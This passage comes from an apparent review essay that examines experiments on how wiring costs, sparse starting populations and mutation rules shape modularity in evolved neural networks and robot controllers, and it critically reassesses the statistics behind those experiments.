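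Another possible network sends the four left inputs to one node and the four right inputs to another. Both nodes connect to a third, and two more connections lead from there to the output. This network has 12 connections and an optimised Q of 0.49. Real solutions are probably more complicated than either of these networks, since connection strengths and thresholds can take only a few values. But a task that requires many signals to come together in one place can lower modularity even in a very sparse network. The gap between the two retina tasks could therefore come from density, from this kind of wiring, or from both.

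### Do the modules match the two halves?

Q can rise even if the modules don't separate the left inputs from the right ones. So Clune and colleagues divided each final network into the two groups that maximised Q, and checked whether the left inputs were in one group and the right inputs in the other. The inputs were separated this way in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it.

The comparison with performance-only networks exaggerates what the task contributes. If those networks are so dense that all eight inputs fall into one module, as Ellefsen and colleagues found, their modules cannot separate the left inputs from the right. A better baseline is how often sparse networks would make this separation by chance. Eight inputs can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. If all were equally likely, the left–right division would appear in about 3% of runs, or one or two runs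 out of 50. It would be rarer still if the groups could differ in size, because there would then be 127 possible divisions.

With a cost on length, however, these divisions are not equally likely. The inputs lie in a row, with the four left pixels together and the four right pixels together. Neighbouring inputs can share a hidden node through short connections, so the cost favours groups of neighbours whatever the task is. If each group had to be an unbroken block, there would be only seven possible divisions, and the left–right one would come up 14% of the time. If the blocks also had to be equal in size, only the left–right division would be possible. Geometry alone could thus produce that division anywhere from 3% to 100% of the time, depending on how strongly it constrains the groups, so the figure of 56% is hard to interpret.

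The cost on the number of connections avoids this problem because it ignores their length. Only the task then distinguishes one input from another, so the 3% baseline is reasonable. The left–right division still appeared in 26 of 50 runs (52%), where chance would give one or two. Sparsity alone cannot explain this, because it can make networks easy to divide but doesn't favour dividing them between the fourth pixel and the fifth.

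A likely explanation is that the task determines which connections a network can lose without performing worse. Whether the left half shows an object depends on how its four pixels combine, so a network needs connections that bring them together. It does not need to mix left and right pixels before the final step. Selection under a wiring cost can therefore remove many connections between the halves, but fewer within each half.

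Rewarding modularity directly seems to work less well. Ellefsen and colleagues selected networks for performance and high Q, with no connection cost. The resulting networks were more modular than those from any other method they tried, but the modules matched the left–right division in only 22% of runs. The comparison with 56% or 52% is rough, because they did not force each network into exactly two groups, and because their second objective counted in every comparison instead of a quarter of them. A lower figure still makes sense, because many different divisions can give a high Q, and selecting for Q does not favour the one that suits the task.

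A network can separate the inputs without solving the subproblems separately, so Clune and colleagues also looked for pairs of nodes in which one node gave the correct answer for the left half of every image and the other gave it for the right half. They found such pairs in 39% of runs with the cost on length, but in only 10% with the cost on number. (They print a p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁹ for this difference, which is too small for 50 runs per condition. Recalculating it from the percentages gives between 0.001 and 0.002, so the difference is still unlikely to be chance.) The two costs differed most clearly on this measure. The measure may understate how well the networks under the cost on number divided the work, since a module could spread its answer over several nodes. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* allowed for this by also counting a subproblem as solved if the summed output of several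 nodes in the same layer gave the answer.

Modules matched the subproblems more closely on tasks whose parts are easier to separate. Clune and colleagues evolved networks to compute five separate "exclusive or" functions, each of which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is on. They also evolved networks on a task made of nested versions of this function, which split into two independent parts. On both tasks, nearly every run with a cost on wiring length produced separate modules for the separate problems, and almost no run without it did.

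### Why cheaper networks also performed better

The median network that evolved under the cost on length was perfect at the task, while the median performance-only network got 98% of the images right, making about five mistakes. In a related experiment, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs to obtain 50 perfect networks with the cost, and 320 runs without it.

They suggest two reasons. One is that a network with fewer connections has fewer parameters to tune. Each connection's strength changes with probability 2/n, where n is the number of connections, so an offspring has about two changed strengths on average, whatever the network's size. A given connection therefore changes about once in 15 offspring in a network with 30 connections, but about once in 45 in a network with 90. Evolution can try new values for each connection three times as often in the smaller network.

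The other reason is that modules confine the effects of mutations. If separate parts of the network recognise left and right objects, a mutation that improves recognition on the left is unlikely to worsen recognition on the right. This advantage requires modules that match the task, whereas having fewer parameters would help any sparse network, modular or not.

The same two explanations apply to how fast networks adapt. When Clune and colleagues changed the task from detecting objects on both sides to detecting an object on either side, perfect networks that had evolved under the wiring cost needed a median of three generations to solve the new task, while performance-only networks needed 65. For the opposite change, the medians were 12 generations with the cost and 222.5 without it.

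Ellefsen and colleagues later created a retina task with no separable halves by choosing the 64 target images at random. Networks selected for high Q performed worse than networks selected for performance alone. This fits the idea that modules help only when they match parts of the task, but recognising 64 arbitrary images may also require many connections, which high modularity would discourage.

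*The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* also selected networks for low cost and against modularity. These networks adapted to a new task significantly faster than performance-only networks, even though they were no more modular. Modularity, at least as measured by Q, is therefore not necessary for the gain in speed. The paper attributes the gain to the networks' hierarchical structure, but having fewer connections to tune could also explain it. The networks also solved more of the task's subproblems than performance-only networks, so they may have divided the work in a way that Q does not detect.

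Performance-only selection doesn't find sparse, modular networks, even if they are easier to improve. In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh found that it failed to do so even though large modular networks can process information slightly more efficiently than non-modular ones. The retina task offers a plausible reason. Mouret and Clune describe the task as deceptive, meaning that a series of small improvements can lead away from the best solutions. Many performance-only populations ended in a part of the high-wiring-cost, non-modular region where even the dedicated search for good networks had found no perfect ones. To leave that region, the networks would have had to lose many connections, and performance-only selection favors losing a connection only if the network also does the task better.

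## Sparse starting populations, and a robot task that defeats them

Clune and colleagues could not tell whether sparsity produces modules without a wiring cost, because their networks stayed just as dense when mutation favoured losing connections. Bernatskiy and Bongard (2015), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Structural Modularity and Sparsity for Faster Network Evolution*, started with sparse networks instead. If a cost makes networks modular only by making them sparse, networks that start nearly empty should become modular sooner than networks that start dense, and perhaps without any cost at all.

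### Starting with a single connection

The program creates each member of a sparse starting population by applying one mutation to a network with no connections. A mutation can add a connection, delete one or change the strength of one, and if the program picks an impossible change, it picks again. An empty network has nothing to delete or change, so each network gets exactly one connection in a random place. In the dense populations that Bernatskiy and Bongard used for comparison in later work, every possible connection gets a strength of −1, 0 or 1 at random. A strength of 0 means no connection, so about two-thirds of the possible connections are present.

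*Modularity and Sparsity*, co-written by Bernatskiy and Bongard, reports that sparse starting populations evolved modularity faster than dense ones when selection rewarded both performance and a low connection cost. Bernatskiy and Bongard's own 2018 paper adds that modularity can evolve from a sparse start even without a connection cost, although it tends to decrease later in the run. *Morphological Modularity Can Enable the Evolution of Robot Behavior to Scale Linearly* (2016) also presents sparse starting populations as a way to exploit the link between sparsity and modularity. These later accounts give the direction of the effects but not their size.

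The result with a wiring cost is weak evidence about the mechanism. The cost pushes both populations towards sparse networks, and one population is sparse from the beginning, so it has a head start whatever causes modularity.

The result without a cost is more informative, because the two populations then differ only in sparsity at the start. But if the statistical claim is right, Q would rise and fall in much the same way in networks that do nothing. A network with one connection has an optimised Q of zero. If it gains four more and none of the five share a node, Q is 0.8. As it gains further connections, more of them share nodes, and Q falls again. A population that begins with one connection and slowly gains more will therefore usually pass through a stage of high modularity, even if its modules have nothing to do with the task.

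### Why the modularity fades

A sparse start determines how many connections the first networks have, but nothing keeps the number low afterwards. In the 2018 paper, a mutation to the network adds a connection with probability 0.1, deletes one with probability 0.1, and otherwise flips the sign of an existing one. If connections make no difference to performance, their number follows a random walk. Away from its limits, the number does not change on average, but its variance grows by 0.2 with every mutation. After t mutations, the standard deviation is about √(0.2t), which is 10 after 500 mutations.

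A network that starts with one connection has almost none to lose, so it mostly gains them. After 500 mutations, it has eight or nine connections on average, if there is room for many more.

The number of possible connections also sets an upper limit on the walk. Additions and deletions are equally likely at any number of connections, so a network eventually spends about equal time at each number and averages about half the maximum. Populations that start dense drift down to the same average. The time this takes grows with the square of the maximum. With 18 possible connections, the starting point hardly matters after several hundred mutations, but with 200, its influence takes tens of thousands of mutations to fade.

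A sparse start only delays the drift towards density, but a connection cost acts in every generation, so even a weak one can keep a network sparse indefinitely. For example, if selection kept added connections only 90% as often as it kept deletions, a network with 200 possible connections would settle at about 10 on average, instead of 100 without a cost.

Real connections affect performance, so this calculation is only a baseline. In the retina experiment, selection must have favoured networks that kept or gained connections, since biased mutation did not make them sparser. If other tasks are similar, networks that start sparse will gain connections faster than in the random walk, and their modularity will decline sooner.

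The mutation rates themselves are slightly uncertain. In 2018, Bernatskiy and Bongard say they used the same kind of mutation as in their 2015 and 2017 papers. But Bernatskiy and Bongard give different probabilities in 2017, namely 0.25 for an addition, 0.25 for a deletion and 0.5 for a change of value. At those rates the standard deviation is √(0.5t), or about 16 after 500 mutations, so the drift is faster but otherwise the same. (Here t counts the mutations along a single line of descent. In these experiments that is at most one per generation, and often less, because the program copies the best networks unchanged.)

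### A stack of rotating pointers

If sparse starts help because sparse networks are often modular, they might hurt on a task that modular networks cannot perform. Bernatskiy and Bongard built such a task in 2017 with a simulated robot called the Arrowbot. It has N segments stacked on a fixed base, like a road sign with arrows that can turn, and each segment has to point at its own target. A motor at each joint turns a segment relative to the one below it, and every segment above turns with it.

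The robot has two sensors for each of its N segments. A joint sensor measures the angle between the segment and the one below. A target sensor, which can be mounted on any segment or the base, measures the angle between whatever it is mounted on and the segment's target. Connections run directly from the 2N sensors to the N motors, so there are 2N² possible connections.

Bernatskiy and Bongard compared two ways of mounting the target sensors. In one layout, each target sensor sits on its own segment and measures how far off target that segment points. The robot needs only N connections, one from each target sensor to the motor of the same segment. Each motor turns until its sensor reads zero. If a lower segment moves and swings the upper ones off target, their sensors detect the error and their motors correct it. The controller consists of N separate modules with one connection each and does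 not use the joint sensors.

In the other layout, all the target sensors sit on the base. They measure where the targets are, but not where the pointers are, so the robot has to combine their readings with the joint angles. Bernatskiy and Bongard proved that no controller made of disconnected parts can do this.

The reason is that neighbouring joints need the same information. Let T₂, T₃ and T₄ be the directions of the second, third and fourth targets, counted from the bottom. When all the pointers are right, the joint between segments 2 and 3 has an angle of T₃ − T₂, so the part of the controller that sets it must receive both T₂ and T₃. The next joint up has an angle of T₄ − T₃, so the part that sets it must receive T₃ and T₄. Both parts can only get T₃ from the same sensor, so that sensor connects them. Shared sensors link each joint to the next in the same way, all the way up the stack.

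Every joint sensor also has to influence some motor, because otherwise nothing would correct that joint if it were slightly off. So all N motors and 2N sensors belong to one connected network, and connecting 3N nodes takes at least 3N − 1 connections.

A network also needs no more than 3N − 1 connections. It can connect each motor positively to its own target sensor, and negatively to its own joint sensor and to the target sensor of the segment below. The bottom segment has no segment below it, so its motor needs only two connections. Each joint then turns until its angle equals the difference between the two targets.

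### Disconnected is not the same as modular

Bernatskiy and Bongard call a controller modular only if it falls into two or more pieces with no connections between them. They chose this definition because their proof depends on it, and they point out that a controller can have a high Q without meeting it. The base-mounted Arrowbot is a good example. This table shows the simplest controllers just described for both layouts, with their optimised Q:

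| Segments | Possible connections | Connections, sensors on segments | Q | Connections, sensors on base | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 0.80 | 14 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 200 | 10 | 0.90 | 29 | 0.66 |

Measured by Q, the base-mounted controllers are less modular than the others, but still quite modular. With ten segments, they score 0.66, well above the median of 0.42 for networks evolved on the retina task with a cost on length. Sparsity probably explains much of this high score, because 29 connections among 30 nodes give an average degree of just under 2. The proof rules out complete separation, which is a much stronger condition than having few connections between groups.

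In one respect the definition is less demanding than requiring a high Q, because it counts an unused sensor as a separate piece. When the robot has three segments and the target sensors are on the segments, a controller can connect every target sensor to every motor and still solve the task, if the signs of the nine connections are right. This controller's optimised Q is zero, but the definition, taken literally, counts it as modular because the three joint sensors are not connected to anything.

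Separate pieces in a controller also don't make the robot's behaviour separate. *Morphological Modularity Can Enable the Evolution of Robot Behavior to Scale Linearly* points out that when a robot moves, its sensor readings change, and that the movement of one part can change what the sensors on other parts detect. In the Arrowbot, the modules influence one another whenever a lower segment turns.

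### Evolution on the two layouts

The 2017 experiment used the two-objective method of Clune and colleagues. The cost was based on the number of connections and applied in every comparison. Each run had a population of 50 and lasted 500 generations, with 50 runs for each combination of layout, starting population and robot size (three, five or ten segments). In each test, all the pointers started at an angle of zero. One target was at an angle of 1 and the others were at zero, so a robot that never moved had an error of 1.

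With the sensors on the segments, sparse starts worked very well. All but three of the 150 runs ended with near-zero error. Those three used robots with ten segments and had not reached it after 500 generations. Bernatskiy and Bongard also report that every run reached near-zero error within 30 generations, which can't be true of the ten-segment robots. They say this right after describing tests with three targets, so they probably mean robots with three segments.

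With the sensors on the base, none of the 150 runs from a sparse start improved on the initial error, at any robot size. Runs from dense starts also did poorly, but less so. At ten segments, most of them also failed to improve on the initial error.

Sparse populations could succeed on the first layout even if modular solutions were uncommon among sparse networks, because they start much closer to this particular solution. A dense controller for ten segments has about 133 connections, and each offspring differs from its parent by a single mutation, so reaching the solution with ten connections takes more than 100 generations even if every mutation deletes a connection. A network that starts with one connection needs only nine or ten additions.

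Bernatskiy and Bongard attribute the failures on the second layout to partial solutions that are hard to improve. A controller may get the upper segments right by relying on how the lower ones behave. Any mutation that improves a lower segment then changes that behaviour and probably spoils the upper ones. They argue that sparse starts and a connection cost make this worse, because the lower segments usually stay still in a sparse controller, and that behaviour is especially easy to rely on.

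The set-up suggests that most of the sparse runs got stuck even earlier, with no connections. On this layout, a single connection from a target sensor to a motor makes the motor turn at constant speed until the test ends, which leaves an error far above 1. A single connection from a joint sensor does nothing, because the joints start at zero and nothing moves them. So no controller with one connection beats an empty one, which has an error of 1 and no wiring cost.

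An empty controller appears almost immediately, because the first parents have only one connection and about a quarter of mutations delete one. Unless some controller has already got its error below 1, the empty one then beats every other member of the population and becomes the only parent. Its offspring each have one connection, and all lose to it. A controller with two connections could do better, because the top segment can find its target if its motor receives input from both its target sensor and its joint sensor. But an empty controller would need two mutations at once to produce one, and the program makes only one.

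The next steps would be even harder. Each segment below the top one needs three more connections, and on the most direct route to the solution, the error does not fall until all three exist. When the sensors are on the segments, each correct connection reduces the error by itself, as long as evolution adds the connections from the top of the stack down.

This matters for the argument about common solutions because the sparse region did contain a solution. With ten segments, a controller with only 29 of the 200 possible connections and a Q of 0.66 does the task perfectly, but populations that started among sparse networks never found it. If no series of small improvements leads to the modular solutions in a region, knowing how common they are doesn't help much in predicting what evolution will find there.

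The experiment cannot show whether a sparse start alone would have been as harmful, because every run also had a connection cost. Without that cost, a network with a useless connection from a joint sensor would have survived as well as a network without one. A second mutation could then have made the connection useful, so some populations might have escaped.

### Letting the body evolve too

In the 2018 study, Bernatskiy and Bongard let the positions of the target sensors evolve along with the controller. In the main experiments, one mutation in five moved a sensor up or down by one segment, and the rest changed the controller. Three segments allow 64 layouts, and ten segments allow almost 26 billion. They proved that for each of these layouts, some controller can bring the error to zero, so a bad layout makes the task harder for evolution but never impossible.

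They also varied how often the connection cost counted when the program compared two robots, from never to always in steps of 5%. They ran 100 runs at each setting, with larger populations and more generations for larger robots:

| Segments | Population | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 600 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 200 | 4,000 |

Populations that started dense reliably found the layout with every target sensor on its own segment only when the cost counted in every comparison. The error also fell sharply only as the share of comparisons in which the cost counted approached 100%. On the retina task, by contrast, a cost that counted in 10% of comparisons was enough to raise modularity.

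Sparse starts gave lower final errors at every setting. With three segments, a sparse start without a cost ended with about the same error as a dense start with the full cost. The sparse populations also came closer to the segment-mounted layout on average. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that a sparse start can replace a cost, but it concerns only performance and body shape. Bernatskiy and Bongard did not report Q for these robots, and the controller with nine connections shows that a robot with this layout can solve the task with a Q of zero.

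The benefit of a sparse start shrank as robots got larger. Bernatskiy and Bongard had expected this, because modularity from a sparse start fades over time and larger robots need more generations. But neutral drift does not explain the result well, because drift alone would have kept the larger robots sparse for longer. With three segments, 600 generations include up to about 480 mutations to the controller, enough to erase most of the influence of the starting point. With ten segments, there can be about 3,200 mutations, but a random walk would still leave a network with only about 20 of its 200 possible connections.

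One possible explanation is that small robots solve the task before drift matters. In an experiment with three segments and a dense start, runs took at most about 200 generations to reach a low error, and a sparse start is faster. Larger robots also need many more improvements, and selection may add connections much faster than drift does, including some that later get in the way. The ten-segment task may also be hard mostly because it requires finding a good layout among billions, which a sparse start helps with only indirectly.

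The order of events supports the idea that the body matters. In most of the three-segment runs with a dense start, the error became low only after the population had found the segment-mounted layout, and in nearly all runs it became low only after the population had come within one misplaced sensor of that layout. Even then, some runs needed more than 50 further generations. Bernatskiy (2018) concludes in *Improving Scalability of Evolutionary Robotics with Reformulation* that how well modularity-biased evolution performs depends heavily on the robot's body.

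### A smaller search or separate parts

Modular networks may adapt quickly because their parts can improve independently. Bernatskiy and Bongard caution that the reason may simply be that modular networks have fewer connections, which leaves evolution fewer networks to search.

An Arrowbot with three segments has 18 possible connections, each of which can be positive, negative or absent, so there are about 387 million possible controllers. Only 7,177 of them have three connections or fewer. With ten segments there are about 3 × 10⁹⁵ possible controllers, of which about 2 × 10¹⁹ have ten connections or fewer. A population that stays sparse therefore avoids nearly all possible controllers, whether or not its networks are modular.

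On the base-mounted layout, dense starts did better than sparse ones, even though sparse controllers make up a much smaller space to search. With three segments, the simplest solution has eight connections, and only about 4% of all controllers have that many or fewer. A smaller search is not always faster, because evolution also needs a path along which single mutations bring improvements. The separate modules provide such a path on the segment-mounted layout, where sparse starts did help.

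This is some evidence that independent parts contribute to the speed, but the two layouts also differ in other ways. The base-mounted robot needs almost three times as many connections, which would slow evolution even if each connection helped by itself. Evolution gets stuck at the empty controller only because of the wiring cost and the rule of one mutation at a time. A fairer comparison would use two tasks whose simplest solutions have the same number of connections, but where only one solution splits into separate parts. If sparse starts sped up evolution equally on both tasks, the smaller search space would be the better explanation.

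## Swimming robots selected for performance alone

Networks that start sparse become denser as they evolve unless something keeps them sparse. Selection for performance alone might do this if sparse controllers work better. *Modularity and Sparsity*, a 2016 study by Livingston and colleagues, tested this idea by selecting physical robots for performance without penalizing connections.

### Ten light-seeking robots

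The robots, called Tadros, are plastic food containers about 14 cm across with a flapping tail. They swim in a round tank three metres wide, with a single lamp above its centre. Two light sensors on the rim feed a controller with six hidden nodes and two outputs. One output sets how fast the tail flaps, and the other sets its angle, which steers the robot. A third light sensor, separate from the controller, measures the light the robot collects. A robot's fitness is the average amount of light it collects over two five-minute trials, so it does best by swimming to the lamp and staying near it.

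The controller has 60 possible connections: 12 from the sensors to the hidden nodes, 36 among the hidden nodes (including one from each node to itself) and 12 from the hidden nodes to the outputs. Each has a strength of −1, 0 (no connection) or 1. The first ten controllers were random, with about 40 connections each. In every generation, Livingston and colleagues copied the best controller unchanged and produced nine mutated offspring, mostly from the better performers. Each connection mutated with probability 0.03. They ran evolution once, for ten generations, and tested 100 controllers in all.

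Mean fitness doubled, but neither Q nor sparsity showed a trend. Mean optimised Q was only 0.085. Sparsity ranged from 0.30 to 0.43 (42 to 34 connections), so no controller was close to sparse.

The mutation rule helps explain this. Mutating a missing connection always adds it, but mutating an existing one removes it only half the time and otherwise flips its sign. Gains and losses therefore balance at 40 connections, the number the population started with.

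Livingston and colleagues had predicted that sparsity and modularity would both rise if the first population contained some sparse networks. They also wrote that a failed prediction would count against the hypothesis. But fewer than 1% of random controllers have 30 connections or fewer, so a first population of ten was very unlikely to contain a sparse one. The failure therefore provides little evidence for or against the hypothesis.

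### Selection gradients

Despite the missing trend, Livingston and colleagues concluded that selection acted directly on sparsity and only indirectly on modularity. They relied on selection gradients, a tool from field biology. Lande and Arnold introduced this method in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983) to separate selection on one trait from selection on others that vary with it.

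Suppose sparse robots collect more light, and sparse robots also tend to be modular. Modular robots will then collect more light on average even if modularity does nothing for them. Regressing fitness on both traits at once can separate the two. Each trait's coefficient, its selection gradient β, estimates how fitness changes with that trait when the other stays the same. With both traits measured in standard deviations and a correlation of r between them, the total selection on Q is

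β(Q) + r × β(sparsity)

The first term is direct selection on modularity and the second is indirect selection through sparsity. Among the Tadros, r was 0.407. With that value and no direct selection on modularity, selection on sparsity would act on Q about 41% as strongly as on sparsity itself.

Livingston and colleagues ran a separate regression for each generation, using five traits: the sparsity of the whole network, the sparsity of three parts of it (the connections among hidden nodes, those to the turning output and those to the flapping output), and Q. The gradient for Q was never the largest. Selection was strongest on the sparsity of the connections to the two motor outputs, favouring sparsity in generation 7 and opposing it in generation 8.

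### Five traits, ten robots

Each regression fits five gradients and a constant to ten robots. Even five traits unrelated to fitness would, on average, appear to explain 56% of its variation. Hersch and Phillips (2004), in *Power and Potential Bias in Field Studies of Natural Selection*, recommend measuring at least several hundred individuals.

Four of the five traits measure sparsity, so it isn't surprising that Q never had the largest gradient. If each trait were equally likely to have the largest gradient in each generation, there would be about an 11% chance that Q never had it in ten generations.

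The four sparsity measures also overlap, since the whole network includes the three parts. Chong, Fung and Stinchcombe (2018) warn in *A note on measuring natural selection on principal component scores* that highly correlated traits cause problems for this kind of regression. Here the overlap changes what the gradients mean, because if total sparsity and the sparsity of the other two parts stay fixed, a controller can lose a connection to its turning output only by gaining one from its sensors. A positive gradient for that output therefore suggests that the fitter robots had connections in different places rather than fewer connections.

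Livingston and colleagues interpret the reversal between generations 7 and 8 as selection for an intermediate sparsity, but sampling error is at least as plausible an explanation. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, says that even for wild populations it is unclear how much of the observed fluctuation in selection is real.

The fitness scores were noisy too. When Livingston and colleagues gave the best robot 20 more trials, the standard deviation of its scores was 74% of their mean, compared with 52% for the trials of all ten robots in its generation. If one robot's scores vary that much, two trials are a poor guide to which robot is better.

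That leaves the correlation between Q and sparsity, which one would expect even in random networks. Its reported significance also assumes that the 100 controllers were independent, although many were close relatives. Seven of the final ten descended from one founder and three from another.

Q did not rise during the run, so even if the gradients are right, there was no lasting increase in modularity for selection on sparsity to explain.

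### A programming fault and a lucky founder

The hidden nodes add up the signals they receive and pass them to one another at every time step, and nothing keeps the totals small. The robots' processors stored these totals as 16-bit numbers with a maximum of 32,767. A sensor reading can be as high as 250, and a value that started there and doubled at each step would pass the limit in eight steps. Once past the limit, the stored numbers jumped wildly between positive and negative, as did the motor signals. Livingston and colleagues discovered this only after collecting their data. They say it happens whenever a hidden node connects to itself, and only about one random controller in 700 has no such connection.

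Livingston and colleagues found that the best robot's turning signal depended weakly on its light sensors, so the robot was still using some information from them. But they also give a different reason, arising from the fault, for selection to favour sparse connections to the motors. If nothing connects to the flapping output, the tail flaps steadily at its maximum rate, which removes one source of noise. The advantage of sparsity may therefore be specific to faulty controllers.

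The population did not have to evolve this remedy either, because the founder with seven descendants in the last generation started with no connections to the flapping output. Only one random controller in 729 lacks them all. Most of the founder's descendants inherited this gap along with nearly all of its other wiring, and the best robot of the last generation still shared 90% of its wiring with the founder. The sparsity of the flapping connections therefore largely reflects ancestry here. *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* cautions that unmeasured factors affecting fitness can seriously complicate inferences about selection, and anything else this family inherited could be such a factor.

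Across the 100 controllers, modularity (Q) rose with the sparsity of the turning connections but fell slightly with the sparsity of the flapping connections. The most successful lineage therefore had the kind of sparsity that went with lower modularity, whereas the modularity–sparsity hypothesis predicts that sparser networks will be more modular.

More runs would show whether the pattern depends on one founder. *Embodied Computational Evolution* (2021), a later study from the same laboratory, simulated ten populations of 60 robots for each condition over 100 generations. Another useful control is a population whose parents are chosen regardless of performance. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) included this control, as random-walk evolution, and found that the structural complexity of its networks mostly reflected their size and the mutation rule,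 not selection for the task.

### A better controller, built by hand

Biologists can test a selection gradient by altering the trait. Svensson describes how Malte Andersson cut and glued the tails of male widowbirds and confirmed that longer tails improved mating success. The nearest equivalent for the Tadros is a controller that Livingston and colleagues built by hand. One hidden node connects the left sensor to the turning output, and another connects the right sensor to the flapping output.

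With only four connections, its sparsity is 0.93, and its two separate chains give it a Q of 0.5. Over 20 trials, its average fitness was nearly twice that of the best evolved robot, and its scores varied much less. So selection for performance did not find a much sparser, more modular solution that performed better.

Ten generations were too few to find it, though. On average, an offspring of a controller with 40 connections loses 0.6 connections and gains 0.6. Starting from 40, even a lineage that lost two connections every generation and gained none would have had 22 at the end. A connection cost might therefore also have failed in that time.

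It seems doubtful that the population would ever reach this solution under Livingston and colleagues' mutation rule, although they expect that it eventually would. Mutation would leave only 16% of the hand-built controller's offspring unchanged and would add an average of 1.7 connections per offspring. The program copies the highest-scoring controller exactly, but the trials are so noisy that the best controller would not always score highest. A wiring cost would help remove extra connections even when they do too little harm for the trials to detect.

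The hand-built controller is modular, but it also has no connections among its hidden nodes and so avoids the overflow. Its success therefore isn't evidence that modularity helps. When Livingston and colleagues simulated the best evolved robot's controller without connections among the hidden nodes and fed it the robot's sensor readings, the turning signal followed the sensors closely.

A completely non-modular controller could steer in the same way. Suppose it has all 24 connections from the sensors to the hidden nodes and from the hidden nodes to the outputs, but none among the hidden nodes. Its optimised Q is zero. Since the nodes only add and subtract, one can choose the signs so that the unwanted signals cancel. Both outputs then match the hand-built controller's, apart from a constant factor.

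### Large networks without a cost

Tosh tested performance-only selection on a much larger scale, in simulation. The question was whether networks evolve modules simply because modular networks compute better.

*The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size* (Tosh and McNally, 2015) compared networks with fixed wiring, in which only the connection strengths evolved. The large networks had 96 inputs and 48 hidden nodes, with 4,608 possible connections between them. One design had all of these connections, another had 384 arranged in 12 separate modules, and a third had about 384 placed at random. In three of four set-ups, the modular design did about as well as the fully connected one or better, and it was often slightly better than the random one.

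The comparison with the random design is useful because it holds density fixed. In further runs, with only five repeats each, Tosh and McNally found that modular networks of small to intermediate size did much better than random ones with equally few connections. This supports the possibility suggested by the retina task, that a wiring cost favours modules because they work with fewer connections.

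Tosh then let the wiring evolve as well. The large networks started fully connected, and each connection between the inputs and the hidden nodes switched on or off with probability 0.001 per generation. The task was to respond to 100 of 256 input patterns and ignore the rest. After 10,000 generations, the networks were no more modular than copies in which each input had the same number of connections but was connected to randomly chosen hidden nodes.

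On average, 2,306 connections remained, or 50% of those possible. Chance alone would leave 2,304, because connections appear and disappear at the same rate. The number also varied among the 20 runs about as much as it would by chance. Selection for performance apparently had no effect on the number of connections, so nothing kept the networks sparse. On the retina task, Clune and colleagues likewise found that selection for performance alone did not produce modular networks.

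Tosh tried many variations, including smaller and larger networks, another task and different mutation rates, and none produced modules. In one variation, networks began with no connections between the inputs and the hidden nodes, but chance alone would bring such a network to 43% density within 1,000 generations.

In another variation, lost connections could never return. Chance alone would remove nearly all of them by the end, so the networks were under strong pressure to become sparse. The final networks were less modular than their randomised copies, so the task apparently added no modularity beyond what sparsity provides.

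Tosh attributes the lack of modules to evolution getting stuck. The evolved large networks usually performed worse than the same kind of network with fixed wiring, so better solutions existed that small changes did not reach. This is plausible, but mutation alone may explain the result. A modular network with 384 connections would gain about four per generation and lose fewer than one. Unless the extra connections did noticeable harm, its modules would soon merge. Starting a population from the modular design would test this, but Tosh only mentions that experiment and did not run it.

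Tosh did find a way to produce modules without small steps. A small network evolved for 1,000 generations, then the program duplicated it and gave the copy its own inputs. Repeating this produced 16 modules, and performance generally improved after a brief drop each time. But only the connection strengths could evolve, so no connections could form between the modules. The experiment shows that duplication can improve performance, but not that the modules would last if the wiring could change.

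Munn and Gallagher (2022), in *Modularity in NEAT Reinforcement Learning Networks*, found that modularity rose without a connection cost on three control tasks. On two of them, it kept rising after performance had levelled off. They used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that can add nodes as well as connections, and they suspect that the algorithm is biased towards modular networks. NEAT adds a node by splitting an existing connection in two, which may be one source of such a bias. Each split adds one node and a net total of one connection, so repeated splits bring a dense network's average degree down towards two. Mutation could therefore make networks sparser and raise their Q even if selection favoured neither sparsity nor a high Q.

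## Mutation that makes networks sparse without any cost

Mutation may also make networks sparse, and if sparsity produces modules, these networks should be modular too. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) got sparse networks without any cost by changing how mutations alter the strength of a connection.

### Signals, transcription factors and genes

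The model represents a cell that responds to chemical signals. The signals act on transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on or off. Matrix B lists how strongly each signal affects each transcription factor, and matrix A lists how strongly each transcription factor affects each gene. Negative numbers stand for inhibition, and zero means no connection. With D signals, D transcription factors and D genes, there are 2D² possible connections, or 32 if D is 4.

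A signal can reach a gene through any of the transcription factors. The strength of each route is the product of its two connections, and the signal's total effect on the gene is the sum over all routes. Multiplying the two matrices does this sum for every signal and gene, so AB is the table of total effects. The goal is a table G of desired effects, and the fitness of a network is

F = −Σ (AB − G)²

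where the sum runs over all entries of the table. A perfect network has a fitness of zero. Infinitely many pairs of matrices are perfect for any given goal, and nearly all of them have every possible connection.

In each generation, the program copies a population of 500 networks and mutates some of the copies. It then selects 500 from the originals and copies together, usually by repeatedly drawing four at random and keeping the fittest.

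### Adding and multiplying

Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. Friedlander and colleagues compared this additive rule with a multiplicative one, which multiplies the strength by a random number usually close to 1.

Suppose one connection has a strength of 1 and another has a strength of 0.01. If a typical additive mutation is 0.1 up or down, the strong connection changes to 1.1 or 0.9, and the weak one to 0.11 or −0.09. Either way, the weak connection becomes about ten times as strong. If a typical multiplicative mutation is 10% up or down, the strong connection changes by the same amount as before, but the weak one only changes to 0.011 or 0.009. It would need 49 increases in a row to reach a strength of 1, compared with ten under additive mutation.

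Multiplication also tends to shrink connections, because a 10% increase followed by a 10% decrease leaves 99% of the original strength. But the networks still became sparse when Friedlander and colleagues used multipliers without this bias, which were as likely to double a strength as to halve it.

In the simplest example, a "network" consists of two numbers, x and y, that have to add up to 1. Under additive mutation, populations spread out along the whole line of solutions. Under multiplicative mutation, they gathered near x = 0, y = 1 or x = 1, y = 0. As long as both numbers are positive, neither can rise far above 1 without the sum missing its target, but one can keep halving while the other makes up the difference. Every point on the line has the same fitness, so selection didn't favor sparsity.

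### What the goal allows

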